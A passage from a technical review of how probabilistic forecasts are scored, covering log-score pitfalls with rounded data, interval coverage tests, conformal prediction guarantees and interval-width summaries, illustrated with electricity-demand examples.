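The forecast is no more informative than before, since it gives 31.2 GW the same chance of being the published figure. But the density at every publishable value is now 100 times as high, so the NLPD falls by ln 100 = 4.61 nats, from 1.42 to −3.19. Making the slivers a thousand times thinner lowers the NLPD by another 6.91 nats, and thinner slivers can lower it without limit. Coverage and width hardly change, because each end of an interval moves by at most about 0.05 GW.

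Rounded outcomes have no density. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) explains that their entropy, measured as if they were continuous, is minus infinity, so likelihoods can be arbitrarily high even on test data. Holding back fresh outcomes protects against overfitting but doesn't prevent this. The proof that honesty minimises the log score doesn't rule it out either, because the proof assumes that the true distribution has a density and finite entropy.

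The problem came up in a 2005 contest that tested whether machine-learning methods could give good probabilistic predictions as well as single figures (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006, *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge*). The organisers set several regression and classification tasks, and used traditional losses for the single figures and new ones for the probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery report that, where the outcomes were discrete, the log score encouraged entrants to place artificially high densities on the target values. A low negative log predictive density (NLPD) could therefore reflect knowledge of how the data were recorded, which is real knowledge but not what the organisers wanted to measure.

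Data from outside contests can have this property too. *Nonparametric Probabilistic Regression with Coarse Learners* (Lucena, 2022) uses a standard collection of regression datasets. In one of them the target is a wine rating, always a whole number from 2 to 8, and in another it takes values in steps of 0.001 between 0.95 and 1. Rainfall poses a different problem, because a sensible forecast gives a positive probability to exactly zero rain, and no ordinary density can represent that.

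Gneiting and Raftery give two remedies. One is a score based on the cumulative distribution, such as the CRPS, which barely changes when probability moves a tiny distance. The other treats the publishable values as the only possible outcomes and scores their probabilities. For demand, the scored probability is what the forecast gives to the 0.1 GW cell around the published figure. The honest forecaster and the one with the slivers then both average 3.72 nats, because they agree on the probability of each cell.

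People who build models of images usually take another route, because pixel brightness comes as whole numbers from 0 to 255. They add random noise to each recorded value, spread evenly over the width of one step, and then score the density at the noisy value. *Flow++* (2019) sets out why this works. Let *h* be the step, *u* the noise, and *P*(*y*) the probability that the forecast gives to the cell around *y*. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

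$$\mathbb{E}_u[\ln p(y+u)] \;\le\; \ln \mathbb{E}_u[p(y+u)] \;=\; \ln\frac{P(y)}{h}$$

A forecaster's average score on the noisy values therefore can't be better than the log of the probability they gave the cell, adjusted for the cell's width. The forecaster with the slivers scores terribly, because 99% of the noisy values land between slivers, where the density is zero.

*Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) calls the practice standard. But the resulting score is only a bound, and a forecast whose density varies within a cell scores worse than it would if its cell probabilities were scored directly. *Learning Discrete Distributions by Dequantization* (2020) narrows this gap by learning the shape of the noise instead of keeping it uniform. Evaluators who have the cumulative distribution can avoid the gap by scoring the cell probabilities themselves.

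The log score also depends on how the scale is divided into bins. Lucena divides the wine scale at 2, 2.5, 3.5 and so on up to 7.5 and 8, so the bins for ratings of 2 and 8 are half as wide as the others. A forecast that gives ratings of 7 and 8 the same probability has twice the density at 8. Its log score is therefore 0.69 nats better when the rating turns out to be 8 than when it is 7, purely because the bin is narrower.

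### Densities estimated from samples

The examples so far assume that the evaluator knows the density exactly, but many Bayesian models have no exact formula for it. The forecaster instead estimates it by drawing several thousand plausible sets of parameters, computing the density at the outcome under each set, and averaging. Gustafsson and Villani show that this standard method can give very inaccurate estimates at outliers.

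The averaged density is right on average, but its logarithm is not. Suppose the estimate is equally likely to be half the true density or one and a half times it. The logarithms of those factors are −0.69 and 0.41, which average −0.14, so the estimated NLPD is 0.14 nats too high. More generally, if *p* is the true density at the outcome and *p̂* the estimate,

$$\text{bias of } \ln \hat p \;\approx\; -\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{2p^2}$$

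When the outcome is near the middle of the distribution, most draws give it similar densities and the bias is negligible. When it is far out in a tail, a few draws supply nearly all of the average, and a finite sample often misses the ones that contribute most. Gustafsson and Villani illustrate this with a model that has a single unknown mean and uses only 50 draws. Their formula gives a bias of about 0.0002 nats when the outcome is exactly at the centre and 0.024 nats when it is three standard deviations away. The bias grows exponentially with the squared distance from the centre and tends to be worse in models with many variables.

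They then used the method to choose how strongly a model of US output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate should shrink its coefficients towards prior values. They scored the model on 200 quarters from 1970 to 2019. Five runs that differed only in their random draws selected shrinkage settings of 0.40, 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.45.

Much of the instability came from the third quarter of 1980, when the federal funds rate was unexpectedly low. Even with 20,000 draws, that quarter alone could shift the estimated total log score by 4 to 5 nats. Averaged over 200 quarters, this changes the NLPD by only about 0.02 nats. In a comparison of two models, however, 4 nats multiplies the odds by 55 and 5 nats multiplies them by 148, so random variation in the draws could look like strong evidence for one model.

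Gustafsson and Villani recommend computing the total log score from marginal likelihoods instead. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability density it gives to a whole dataset, averaged over its prior. The log marginal likelihood of all the data minus that of the training data equals the total log score on the remaining quarters. This needs two estimates instead of 200, and neither relies on draws far out in a tail. With this method, four of the five repeated runs chose 0.55 and the other chose 0.50.

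The recommendation depends on an accurate estimate of the marginal likelihood, which is hard to get for very large or irregular models. For a single quarter without an outlier, the older method was less noisy. Heavier tails also helped. With Student's *t* errors, the older method's total score had a standard deviation of 0.54 nats across 50 runs, compared with 0.14 and 0.09 for two versions of the new one.

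### Better log score, worse squared error

A model with a better log score does not always make more accurate point predictions, though people often assume it does. Deshpande and colleagues constructed two counterexamples.

In one case, 100 observations follow a sine wave with a noise variance of 0.1. One model tracks the wave closely, with a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 0.355, but its noise variance is fixed at 1.6. The other model misses the wave and predicts a flat line, with an RMSE of 0.737, but adjusts its noise variance to match its errors. The flat line has the better log score. The accurate model loses because, like the wide demand forecaster, it predicts too much spread. Its standard deviation is at least 1.26, more than three times its typical error.

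Correcting the spread would reverse the result. If a normal forecast uses its own RMSE as a constant standard deviation, its NLPD is ln(RMSE) + 1.42, whatever the shape of the errors. The model that tracks the wave would then beat the flat line by ln(0.737/0.355) = 0.73 nats. Under these conditions the log score and squared error must give the same ranking, so a difference in ranking is a sign that the spread or shape of at least one forecast needs attention.

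In the other case, the outcomes scatter around a straight line with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal noise. Deshpande and colleagues fitted two models to 100,000 points and tested them on 395,000. One model has the right line but assumes normal noise, and the other assumes Laplace noise but forces the line to start at 0.45 instead of 0.

| Model | NLPD | RMSE |
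|---|---|---|
| Right line, wrong noise shape | 1.420 | 1.000 |
| Wrong line, right noise shape | 1.389 | 1.025 |

Each NLPD has a standard error of 0.002, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between the models. A model with both the shape and the line right would have an expected NLPD of 1.347. The wrong shape raises this by about 0.07 nats and the wrong line by about 0.04. Of these two mistakes, only the wrong line affects squared error.

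Neither case shows that the log score is improper or that the distribution it ranked highest was wrong by its own standard. The true distribution would have had the best expected score on both measures, but all the competing models were misspecified, meaning none could match the process that generated the data. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge this but add that real models are always misspecified to some degree. They recommend that researchers state what they want from a forecast and choose the measure accordingly.

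They also cite a result that two distributions can be very close in Kullback-Leibler divergence but have very different means. For example, a demand forecast could give 99.9% of its weight to the correct distribution, centred around 30 GW, and the other 0.1% to values near 10,000 GW. Its expected NLPD would be only 0.001 nats worse than the correct distribution's, but its mean would be about 40 GW, so an operator who planned around the mean would overestimate demand by about 10 GW.

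A better log score doesn't guarantee better conclusions about a model's parameters either. In another of their examples, the model assumed less noise than the data contained. Artificially inflating the uncertainty about its parameters improved the log score, because the extra spread made up for the missing noise. But it also widened the 95% interval for the slope from [0.63, 1.07] to [−0.29, 1.99], so a researcher who chose the version with the best score would no longer have concluded that the slope differed from zero.

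### Medians and trimmed averages

Folie and Hutchinson call NLPD "prone to outliers", so they report the median of the individual scores instead of the mean. Another way to limit the effect of outliers is to drop the worst scores before averaging. Gneiting and Raftery mention a study from 2000 that considered trimmed means for this reason.

Summarising log scores by their trimmed mean or median gives forecasters a reason to be overconfident. Suppose the outcomes are normal and the forecaster knows the true mean and standard deviation. If the forecast is normal with the true mean and *r* times the true standard deviation, the negative log density of each outcome is ln *r* + *z*²/(2*r*²) plus a constant, where *z* is the error in true standard deviations. The best value of *r*² is the mean of *z*² if the evaluator averages the scores, the trimmed mean if they use a trimmed mean, and the median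 if they use the median. The mean of *z*² is 1 and the other two are smaller, so under either of them the forecaster scores best by understating the standard deviation.

| Summary of the scores | Best spread ratio | Coverage of the resulting 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 95% |
| Mean without the worst 1% | 0.96 | 94% |
| Mean without the worst 5% | 0.87 | 91% |
| Median | 0.67 | 81% |

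A forecaster who abandons the normal shape can improve the median score with a much worse forecast. They could spread all the probability evenly over the central range that contains just over half of the outcomes. The median score would be about 0.30 nats, compared with 1.15 for the honest forecast, but the mean would be infinite because outcomes outside that range were given zero probability.

The danger is smaller when the forecasters don't know the evaluator will use a median, or have no stake in the result. Folie and Hutchinson also reported coverage at the 68% level and the average size of errors relative to the stated spread. On their real datasets coverage was close to 68%, but the relative errors were sometimes too large, and they inferred that a few forecasts were highly overconfident. Those forecasts would barely affect the median NLPD, however wrong they were.

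Gustafsson and Villani describe a version of the total score that leaves out chosen periods, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The score on the remaining dates is still proper if the evaluator picks the periods using only information available before the outcomes, because a forecast for a remaining date doesn't affect whether that date counts. But if the evaluator drops periods because their outcomes were extreme, forecasters do best by forecasting as though extremes never happen. For example, if the evaluator discards every evening with demand above 33 GW, a forecaster gets the best expected score by assigning no probability to demand above 33 GW.

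## What interval coverage can and cannot show

Coverage counts every miss equally, whether the outcome is 0.3 GW or 300 GW above the top of a 95% interval. A single extreme outcome therefore can't dominate coverage as it can the log score. But coverage records only whether each outcome fell inside its interval, so evaluators need many forecasts to learn much from it.

### Coverage as an estimate

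If *n* forecasts are independent and each interval has probability *c* of containing its outcome, observed coverage has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

| Independent forecasts | Standard error when true coverage is 95% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points |

Observed coverage of 92% from 100 forecasts is compatible with true coverage of either 95% or 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that true coverage is 90% rather than 95%, an evaluator using a 5% significance test needs about 185 independent forecasts.

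Interval coverage is harder to check when misses are rarer. Under rules that took effect in January 1998, large US trading banks had to forecast their value at risk, the loss they should exceed on only 1% of days. Regulators graded these forecasts by counting the excess losses in 250 trading days (Lopez 1998, *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*). Four or fewer put a bank's model in the green zone, and ten or more put it in the red zone, where the bank had to hold more capital. If excess losses are independent, a correct model has an 89% chance of a green grade, but a model with excess losses on 2% of days still has a 44% chance.

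These figures assume independence, which real forecasts often lack. Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand a week ahead, every day. The forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday share six days of unforeseen weather, so they tend to go wrong together. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) cites a result that the errors of optimal forecasts *h* steps ahead approximately follow a moving average of order *h* − 1. Even optimal forecasts can therefore have correlated errors when they are fewer than *h* steps apart.

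Shared shocks have the same effect. A cold front can push demand above the forecast in every region at once. If forecasts come in groups of *m*, and the hits and misses within a group have correlation ρ, then *n* forecasts are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty regions over 50 days give 1,000 forecasts. With a correlation of 0.2 within each day, they are worth 208, and the standard error is 1.5 points instead of 0.7.

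### Misses that come in runs

For one-step-ahead forecasts, runs of misses are evidence against the forecaster. If yesterday's miss makes a miss today more likely, the forecaster should have widened today's interval. In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) complained that most researchers assumed a constant error variance even when this was clearly false, and that they tested only the overall hit rate. He proposed testing the hit rate and the independence of the misses together.

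For the hit rate, let *x* be the number of misses in *n* forecasts, α the nominal miss rate and α̂ = *x*/*n* the observed one. The statistic is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

$$LR_{\text{rate}} = 2\left[x\ln\frac{\hat\alpha}{\alpha} + (n-x)\ln\frac{1-\hat\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

If the forecaster's true miss rate is α and the misses are independent, this exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time in large samples.

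For independence, count how often each result follows each other result. Write 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss, so that *n*₀₁ is the number of times a miss followed a hit. Let π₀₁ be the share of misses among forecasts that followed a hit, π₁₁ the share among those that followed a miss, and π the share among both together. Then

$$LR_{\text{ind}} = 2\left[n_{00}\ln\frac{1-\pi_{01}}{1-\pi} + n_{01}\ln\frac{\pi_{01}}{\pi} + n_{10}\ln\frac{1-\pi_{11}}{1-\pi} + n_{11}\ln\frac{\pi_{11}}{\pi}\right]$$

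The threshold is again 3.84. The joint test adds the two statistics and has a threshold of 5.99.

Take 60 evenings of demand forecasts with misses on evenings 31, 32 and 33 and hits on all the others. Coverage is exactly 95%, so the hit-rate statistic is zero. The transitions are:

| | Next evening a hit | Next evening a miss |
|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 55 | 1 |
| After a miss | 1 | 2 |

A miss came after 1 of 56 hits and 2 of 3 misses, or 3 of 59 evenings overall. The four terms in the brackets are 1.88, −1.05, −1.05 and 5.15, which add up to 4.93. The independence statistic is twice the unrounded sum, or 9.87. The joint test rejects the forecasts even though their coverage exactly matches the nominal level. If the same three misses were spread out over the 60 evenings, the independence statistic would be only 0.32.

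The 3.84 threshold relies on a large-sample approximation, and three misses are too few for that, but counting gives the same answer here. Three misses can fall among 60 evenings in 34,220 ways, and only 58 of those are consecutive, so three misses placed at random would have a 0.17% chance of being consecutive.

Passing the tests is much weaker evidence about a model than failing them. With 60 forecasts, the hit-rate test accepts any number of misses from one to six. Lopez simulated 250 days of returns whose variance changed from day to day around an average of 1.5, and tested a value-at-risk model that assumed a constant variance of 1.5. The hit-rate test rejected this model in 21% of simulations and the joint test in 25%, although a bank using the model would have held too little capital whenever markets were turbulent.

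The independence test also compares only neighbouring forecasts. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found it inappropriate when volatility follows a regular cycle, and illustrated the problem with intraday returns on FTSE 100 futures. Forecasts of half-hourly demand could have a similar problem. If the intervals are too narrow only at 6 p.m., the misses tend to be multiples of 48 forecasts apart, so comparing neighbouring forecasts doesn't reveal the pattern. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, base their tests on the time between misses instead.

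### How errors cancel in the average

A forecaster can pass all of these tests while knowing nothing about the outcome. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a forecaster who gives the whole number line with probability 95% and the empty set otherwise. Because the choice is random, coverage is 95% on average and in any group of cases, such as winter or summer. The misses are also independent of one another. Any measure of width would reveal the problem, because every interval is either infinitely wide or empty.

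Many forecasters make some intervals too wide and others too narrow, and these errors can offset each other in the average coverage. Suppose a forecaster is aiming for 95% coverage. Half the forecasts are for winter evenings, when demand has a standard deviation of 1 GW, and half are for summer nights, when it is 0.3 GW. If the forecaster knows the means but always uses an interval of ±1.645 GW, the intervals cover 90% of winter outcomes and practically all summer ones, for an average of 95%. But the winter intervals miss twice as often as they should, and the summer intervals are 2.8 times as wide as they need to be.

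Bias and excess width can also cancel in their effect on coverage. If the true standard deviation is 1 GW, and the forecaster states a mean 1 GW too high and a standard deviation of 1.35 GW, the 95% intervals cover 95.0% of outcomes. But nearly all the misses fall below the lower end, and an operator who used these forecasts to guard against shortages would have bought too much capacity every evening. Counting the misses at each end separately reveals the bias, since 2.5% of outcomes should fall beyond each end.

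Coverage over all cases is called marginal coverage, and coverage given the particulars of a case is called conditional coverage. Barber and colleagues explain the difference with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25, provided that older patients' ranges were right more than 95% of the time. (The arithmetic limits how bad this can get. A group with no coverage at all can't make up more than 5% of the patients.)

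One remedy is to calculate coverage separately by season, horizon or type of case, using a few groups chosen in advance where a miss would have serious consequences or the forecaster is likely to have the spread wrong. With many groups, each has too little data. For example, splitting 1,000 independent forecasts by month leaves about 83 in each, so each month's coverage has a standard error of 2.4 points, and one or two of the twelve figures will probably look bad by chance.

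Misses can also cluster in groups that nobody would think to define. *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (Manokhin, 2026) tested DeepNPTS, a neural network that forecasts by sampling from a series' past values. The tests covered 380 forecast windows of 24 hours or 30 days each, from six datasets that included electricity use, taxi trips and exchange rates. The network's 95% intervals contained 66% of the outcomes.

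The 66% average describes few of the windows well. Coverage in the median window was 82%, but in the worst tenth it was at most 3%, so the intervals missed almost every value in the day or month. The standard deviation across windows was 33 points. If the misses had been independent, it would have been 9 or 10. An operator can make up a shortfall in one hour out of three more easily than one that lasts all day, and average coverage doesn't distinguish between them.

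The clustering also makes the 66% less precise than it would be if the 9,720 outcomes in the windows were independent. Even if the windows themselves are independent, a standard deviation of 33 points across 380 windows gives the average a standard error of 1.7 points, about what 780 independent outcomes would give. A standard error of that size is still far too small to explain a gap of 29 points.

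The result may not do the network justice, however. DeepNPTS is meant to learn from many related series, but Manokhin retrained it on each series separately, without tuning it for each dataset. He was also proposing a rival, Conformal Seasonal Pools, which draws on past values from the same season and on past errors, and covered 89%. (The study also puts this method at or above 95% on every dataset, which can't be right if its average is 89%.)

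NPTS, an older method related to DeepNPTS that samples past values with more weight on recent ones, had the best coverage in the study. Its 95% intervals contained 95.0% of outcomes. But it had the worst average CRPS rank of the six methods, and finished last or second to last in 244 of the 380 windows.

### One level says little about shape

A forecaster can have the right coverage at 95% and the wrong coverage at almost every other level. This happens, for example, when outcomes follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom and the forecaster uses a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance.

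| Nominal coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 93.5% |
| 95% | 95.7% |
| 99% | 97.9% |
| 99.9% | 98.9% |

The intervals are too wide for ordinary days and too narrow for extreme ones, and the two errors cancel at about the 96% level. Coverage of the 95% intervals is therefore almost correct, and an evaluator who checks only those would need about 6,500 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the fault. At the 50% level, 100 forecasts would usually be enough. At the 99.9% level, misses are more than ten times as common as they should be, which matters a great deal for emergency planning.

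The probability integral transform (PIT) checks coverage at all levels together. A forecast's PIT value is the probability it gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. For the five demand forecasts at the start, the PIT values are 0.88, 0.34, 0.66, 0.995 and 0.69.

If forecasts are correct, 10% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, 20% below the 20% quantile, and so on. PIT values are then uniform between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat apart from sampling noise. The central 95% interval contains the outcome when the PIT value is between 0.025 and 0.975, so coverage is the share of the histogram between those two points.

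According to Bosse and colleagues, the PIT histogram is U-shaped when forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the tails. It has a hump in the middle when forecasts are too wide, and it usually slopes when they are biased. The forecaster whose mean was 1 GW too high would have too many PIT values near zero, despite 95% coverage.

For the Student's *t* outcomes, a histogram with ten bars has a hump in the middle, where the two middle bars each hold 15.5% of the values and the two end bars each hold 5.7%, instead of 10%. An evaluator would correctly conclude that the forecasts are too wide for ordinary days, but would miss the excess of extreme outcomes, because each end bar combines the far tail with many more moderate outcomes. The tails need a separate check, such as counting the outcomes outside the 99% intervals.

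Bosse and colleagues advise against formal tests of uniformity in most applied settings, because PIT values are often correlated for the same reasons that hits are. A flat PIT histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are ideal. Gneiting and colleagues simulated four forecasters with almost perfectly flat histograms, but only one of them issued the true distributions.

### What the conformal guarantee promises

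The promise of conformal prediction, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state it, is

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here *X* is what the forecaster knows about the new case, *Y* is its outcome, *C* is the interval and α is the permitted miss rate. The simplest method, split conformal prediction, fits a model to half of the past cases and keeps the other half for calibration. It sorts the sizes of the model's errors on the *m* calibration cases from smallest to largest. The interval for the new case is the model's forecast plus or minus the error size whose position in the list is (1 − α)(*m* + 1), rounded up to a whole number.

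With 99 calibration cases and a target of 95%, that is the 95th smallest error. If the new case is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the errors. Assuming no ties, the chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error is therefore 95%. This holds however accurate the model is. A terrible model has large errors, so its intervals are wide but still have the right coverage. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the required rank exceeds the number of calibration errors, and the interval must be the whole number line.

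The new case is "like the others" if it is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of all the cases is equally probable. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this condition.

The guaranteed 95% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. If a forecaster calibrates once and then uses the same width for years, the long-run coverage depends on that one set. With 99 independent calibration cases and continuous errors, that coverage has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points around 95%, so 92% would be unlucky but consistent with the guarantee.

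The coverage guarantee also does not apply to individual cases. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) lists the belief that it does as the first of several misconceptions found in medical papers. This limitation is hard to fix. Barber and colleagues show that if the only assumption is that the cases are exchangeable, a method that guarantees 95% coverage at every value of a continuous feature, such as a patient's exact age, must produce intervals with infinite expected width at almost every value.

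A more modest aim is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude method is to issue 99.5% intervals for everyone. At most 0.5% of all cases then fall outside their intervals, so even if all of these cases are in one such group, they make up at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee this coverage with a substantially smaller expected width. Coverage is easier to guarantee for a restricted class of groups, such as patients similar to the one being treated.

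For forecasts over time, the usual guarantee lapses, because demand in January and July is not exchangeable. Manokhin notes that no conformal method offers an unconditional guarantee for a finite sample of a general time series. Adaptive conformal inference offers a different promise, about the long-run average. It starts from a miss rate α₁ and adjusts it after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

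where err is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers α*ₜ*, which widens the next interval. Adding up the adjustments over *T* forecasts gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, whatever the outcomes, because α*ₜ* can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. It stays close to that range because the interval becomes the whole number line once α*ₜ* falls to zero. The method can therefore issue intervals that cover every possible outcome, as the trivial forecaster does. With α = α₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the formula guarantees only that coverage over 1,000 forecasts is within about 10 points of 95%, though in practice it is often much closer.

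El Halabi and Brandt study forecasts made τ steps ahead, where the outcome needed for each correction arrives τ steps later. They show that the corrections then split into τ separate sequences, each updated once every τ steps. Each sequence uses only *T*/τ outcomes, so the bound is roughly τ times looser.

### Recht's objection

Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, doubts that prediction intervals are a useful picture of uncertainty. He argues that an interval turns a forecast of a quantity into a bet on a yes-or-no event, such as a 95% chance that GDP growth will be between 0 and 7%, and that the 95% depends on modelling decisions nobody can verify. He sees no clear way for an interval to change a decision, except in forecasting contests and a few everyday cases such as carrying an umbrella. In his view, people want to know what to do if the forecaster's story turns out to be wrong,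 and most sources of that uncertainty can't be quantified.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), who work on conformal prediction themselves, call the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals "murky" in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. In *conformal prediction and people* (2024), part of an earlier exchange with Recht, Hullman agreed that quantified uncertainty is always incomplete but still often found it more valuable than a single figure.

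An interval can be used to choose an action. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, choose the action that minimizes expected loss under the worst distribution that the coverage guarantee allows. This requires weighing the worst loss inside the interval against possible losses outside it.

Suppose a grid operator has the 95% interval from 28.04 to 31.96 GW and knows that demand can't exceed 36 GW. Each gigawatt of capacity costs 1 unit and each gigawatt of shortage costs *k* units, with *k* above 1. In the worst case, demand is 31.96 GW with probability 95% and 36 GW with probability 5%. Buying a gigawatt beyond 31.96 GW then costs 1 unit and saves 0.05*k* on average. The operator should stop at the top of the interval if *k* is below 20 and buy 36 GW if *k* is above 20.

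This shows that an interval can inform decisions, but also how much it leaves out. If *k* is 10 and the operator trusts the whole normal distribution behind the interval, the best purchase is the 90% quantile, 31.28 GW, which is cheaper on average than 31.96 GW.

Recht's complaint about unverifiable modelling is weaker for electricity demand than for economic policy. A grid operator learns every day whether demand fell inside the interval, and can check the claimed 95% coverage without trusting the modelling behind it. Twenty years of quarterly GDP forecasts provide only 80 outcomes, so the coverage estimate would have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points even if the outcomes were independent and the economy had not changed over that period. An interval also doesn't provide a plan for the quarters that fall outside it, and such planning is what Recht would most like to see more of in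 forecasting.

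## What interval width measures

Interval width measures how specific a forecast is. An interval from 28 to 32 GW is a far more specific forecast of demand than one from 20 to 40 GW. Width doesn't depend on the outcomes, so it can't show whether that specificity was justified. A forecaster can halve the width of every interval by halving every standard deviation, without learning anything new about demand.

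*Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (Li, Menacho and Rodríguez, 2025) evaluates forecasts of car and cyclone positions. A position has two coordinates, so a region of the plane replaces the interval and its area replaces the width. Each forecast consisted of several sampled tracks. Before applying any conformal method, Li and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to the samples at each time step and computed the ellipse that should contain the true position 90% of the time. The ellipses contained only 69.8% of the car positions and 61.1% of the cyclone positions.

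The ellipses were fairly small, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to undercoverage. If the errors were normal and every ellipse were too small by the same factor, the ellipses would need 1.9 times the area for the cars and 2.4 times the area for the cyclists to reach 90% coverage.

Some of the shortfall probably comes from estimating the spread from only nine sampled tracks per car forecast. Even if the nine samples and the true position were independent draws from one normal distribution, an ellipse fitted this way would contain the true position only 77% of the time.

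### Which average to take

Mean width can give odd results when the forecasts cover quantities of very different sizes. Suppose forecasters A and B issue intervals for demand in nine towns and in the whole country, both with 95% coverage everywhere. Demand has a range of 25 MW in each town and 20,000 MW in the country.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Width for each town (MW) | 10 | 20 |
| Width for the country (MW) | 4,000 | 3,900 |
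| Mean width (MW) | 409 | 408 |
| Median width (MW) | 10 | 20 |
| Geometric mean width (MW) | 18 | 34 |
| Mean of width divided by range | 0.38 | 0.74 |

B has the smaller mean width, although its intervals are twice as wide for nine of the ten series. The 2.5% difference in width for the country is larger in absolute terms than the 100% differences for all the towns combined. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) describes the same effect in scores averaged over locations, where the average implicitly treats some locations as more important than others. The raw mean is still the right choice for a company that must buy reserve capacity for every series at the same price per megawatt.

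The country doesn't affect the median width, but the median can reward bad forecasts. Suppose demand has a standard deviation of 1 GW every evening, so correct 95% intervals are 3.92 GW wide. A forecaster who issues enormous intervals on 49% of evenings needs only 90.2% coverage on the others to reach 95% overall, and the median width falls to 3.31 GW.

Another option is to average the logarithms of the widths, which is equivalent to taking their geometric mean. Halving a width then has the same effect on the average for a town as for the country. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) finds a similar contrast between scores for normal forecasts. The log score treats two quantities with different uncertainties symmetrically, whereas the CRPS penalises errors more in the more uncertain one. But the geometric mean is sensitive to tiny intervals. Shrinking one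 interval in a hundred by a factor of a million lowers the geometric mean by 13% and reduces coverage by at most one percentage point.

Mean interval width divided by the range of the outcomes is usually called prediction interval normalised average width (PINAW). *Crop yield probability density forecasting via quantile random forest and Epanechnikov Kernel* (Gyamerah, Ngare and Ikpe, 2019) uses it for harvests in Ghana. Nobody can calculate PINAW until the outcomes are known, and it tends to fall as the test set grows. The range of independent normal outcomes averages 5.0 standard deviations in a set of 100 and 6.5 in a set of 1,000, so the same correct 95% intervals have a PINAW of about 0.78 in the smaller set and 0.60 in the larger one. A single faulty meter reading can also widen the range and make every interval look narrow.

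Some evaluators instead divide the width by the average error of a naive forecast, such as one that repeats the demand from the same hour a week earlier. This average becomes more stable as data accumulate, but it is close to zero for a series that hardly changes, which makes the scaled width very large.

Evaluators can also divide the width of a forecaster's intervals by the width of a baseline forecaster's. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the 90% intervals of the forecaster who knew μ were 71% as wide as those of the forecaster who always quoted the long-run distribution. This ratio has no units, and it is informative here because both forecasters had the right coverage.

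### Infinite intervals

Adaptive conformal inference can produce infinite intervals, and a single one makes the mean width infinite. Leaving these intervals out of the mean gives the method an unfair advantage if they still count toward its coverage.

For example, suppose demand has a standard deviation of 1 GW on 95% of evenings and 5 GW on the rest. The 95% intervals based on these standard deviations have a mean width of 4.70 GW. A forecaster who issues infinite intervals on the more variable evenings can use slightly narrower ones on the others and still have 95% coverage. The mean of the finite widths is then 3.88 GW, even though the forecaster has given no information about the more variable evenings, which matter most.

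Reporting the share of infinite intervals separately avoids this. *Bellman Conformal Inference* (2024) does so for a method that plans several steps ahead to choose each interval. Planning seven to nine steps ahead instead of three raised the share of infinite intervals from under 1% to as much as 5–6% on two datasets, but average length alone would have favoured the longer plan because it made the average interval marginally shorter.

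Infinite intervals are easier to justify when the outcome is hard to predict. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) checked whether they occurred at such times by running adaptive conformal inference with a large and a small adjustment step on the same simulated data. In one setting, the large step produced 562 infinite intervals. The small step gave a finite interval that missed the outcome in only 53 of those cases (9.4%), so most of the infinite intervals were unnecessary.

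### Central and shortest intervals

The width of a 95% interval also depends on which 95% of the probability it contains. The central interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, while the shortest interval leaves out whichever 5% makes it narrowest. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, note that the two are the same for a symmetric distribution with a single peak, such as the normal, but generally differ otherwise.

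A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm is normally distributed. If the logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the quantity's central 95% interval runs from *e*^−1.96 to *e*^1.96, or 0.141 to 7.099, so its width is 6.96.

For the shortest interval, the density must be the same at both ends. If it weren't, the forecaster could shift the interval slightly towards the end with the higher density, gain more probability than they lost, and then trim the excess. Write the ends as *e*^−*u* and *e*^*v*. The lognormal density at *x* is proportional to exp(−(ln *x*)²/2)/*x*, so equal densities require

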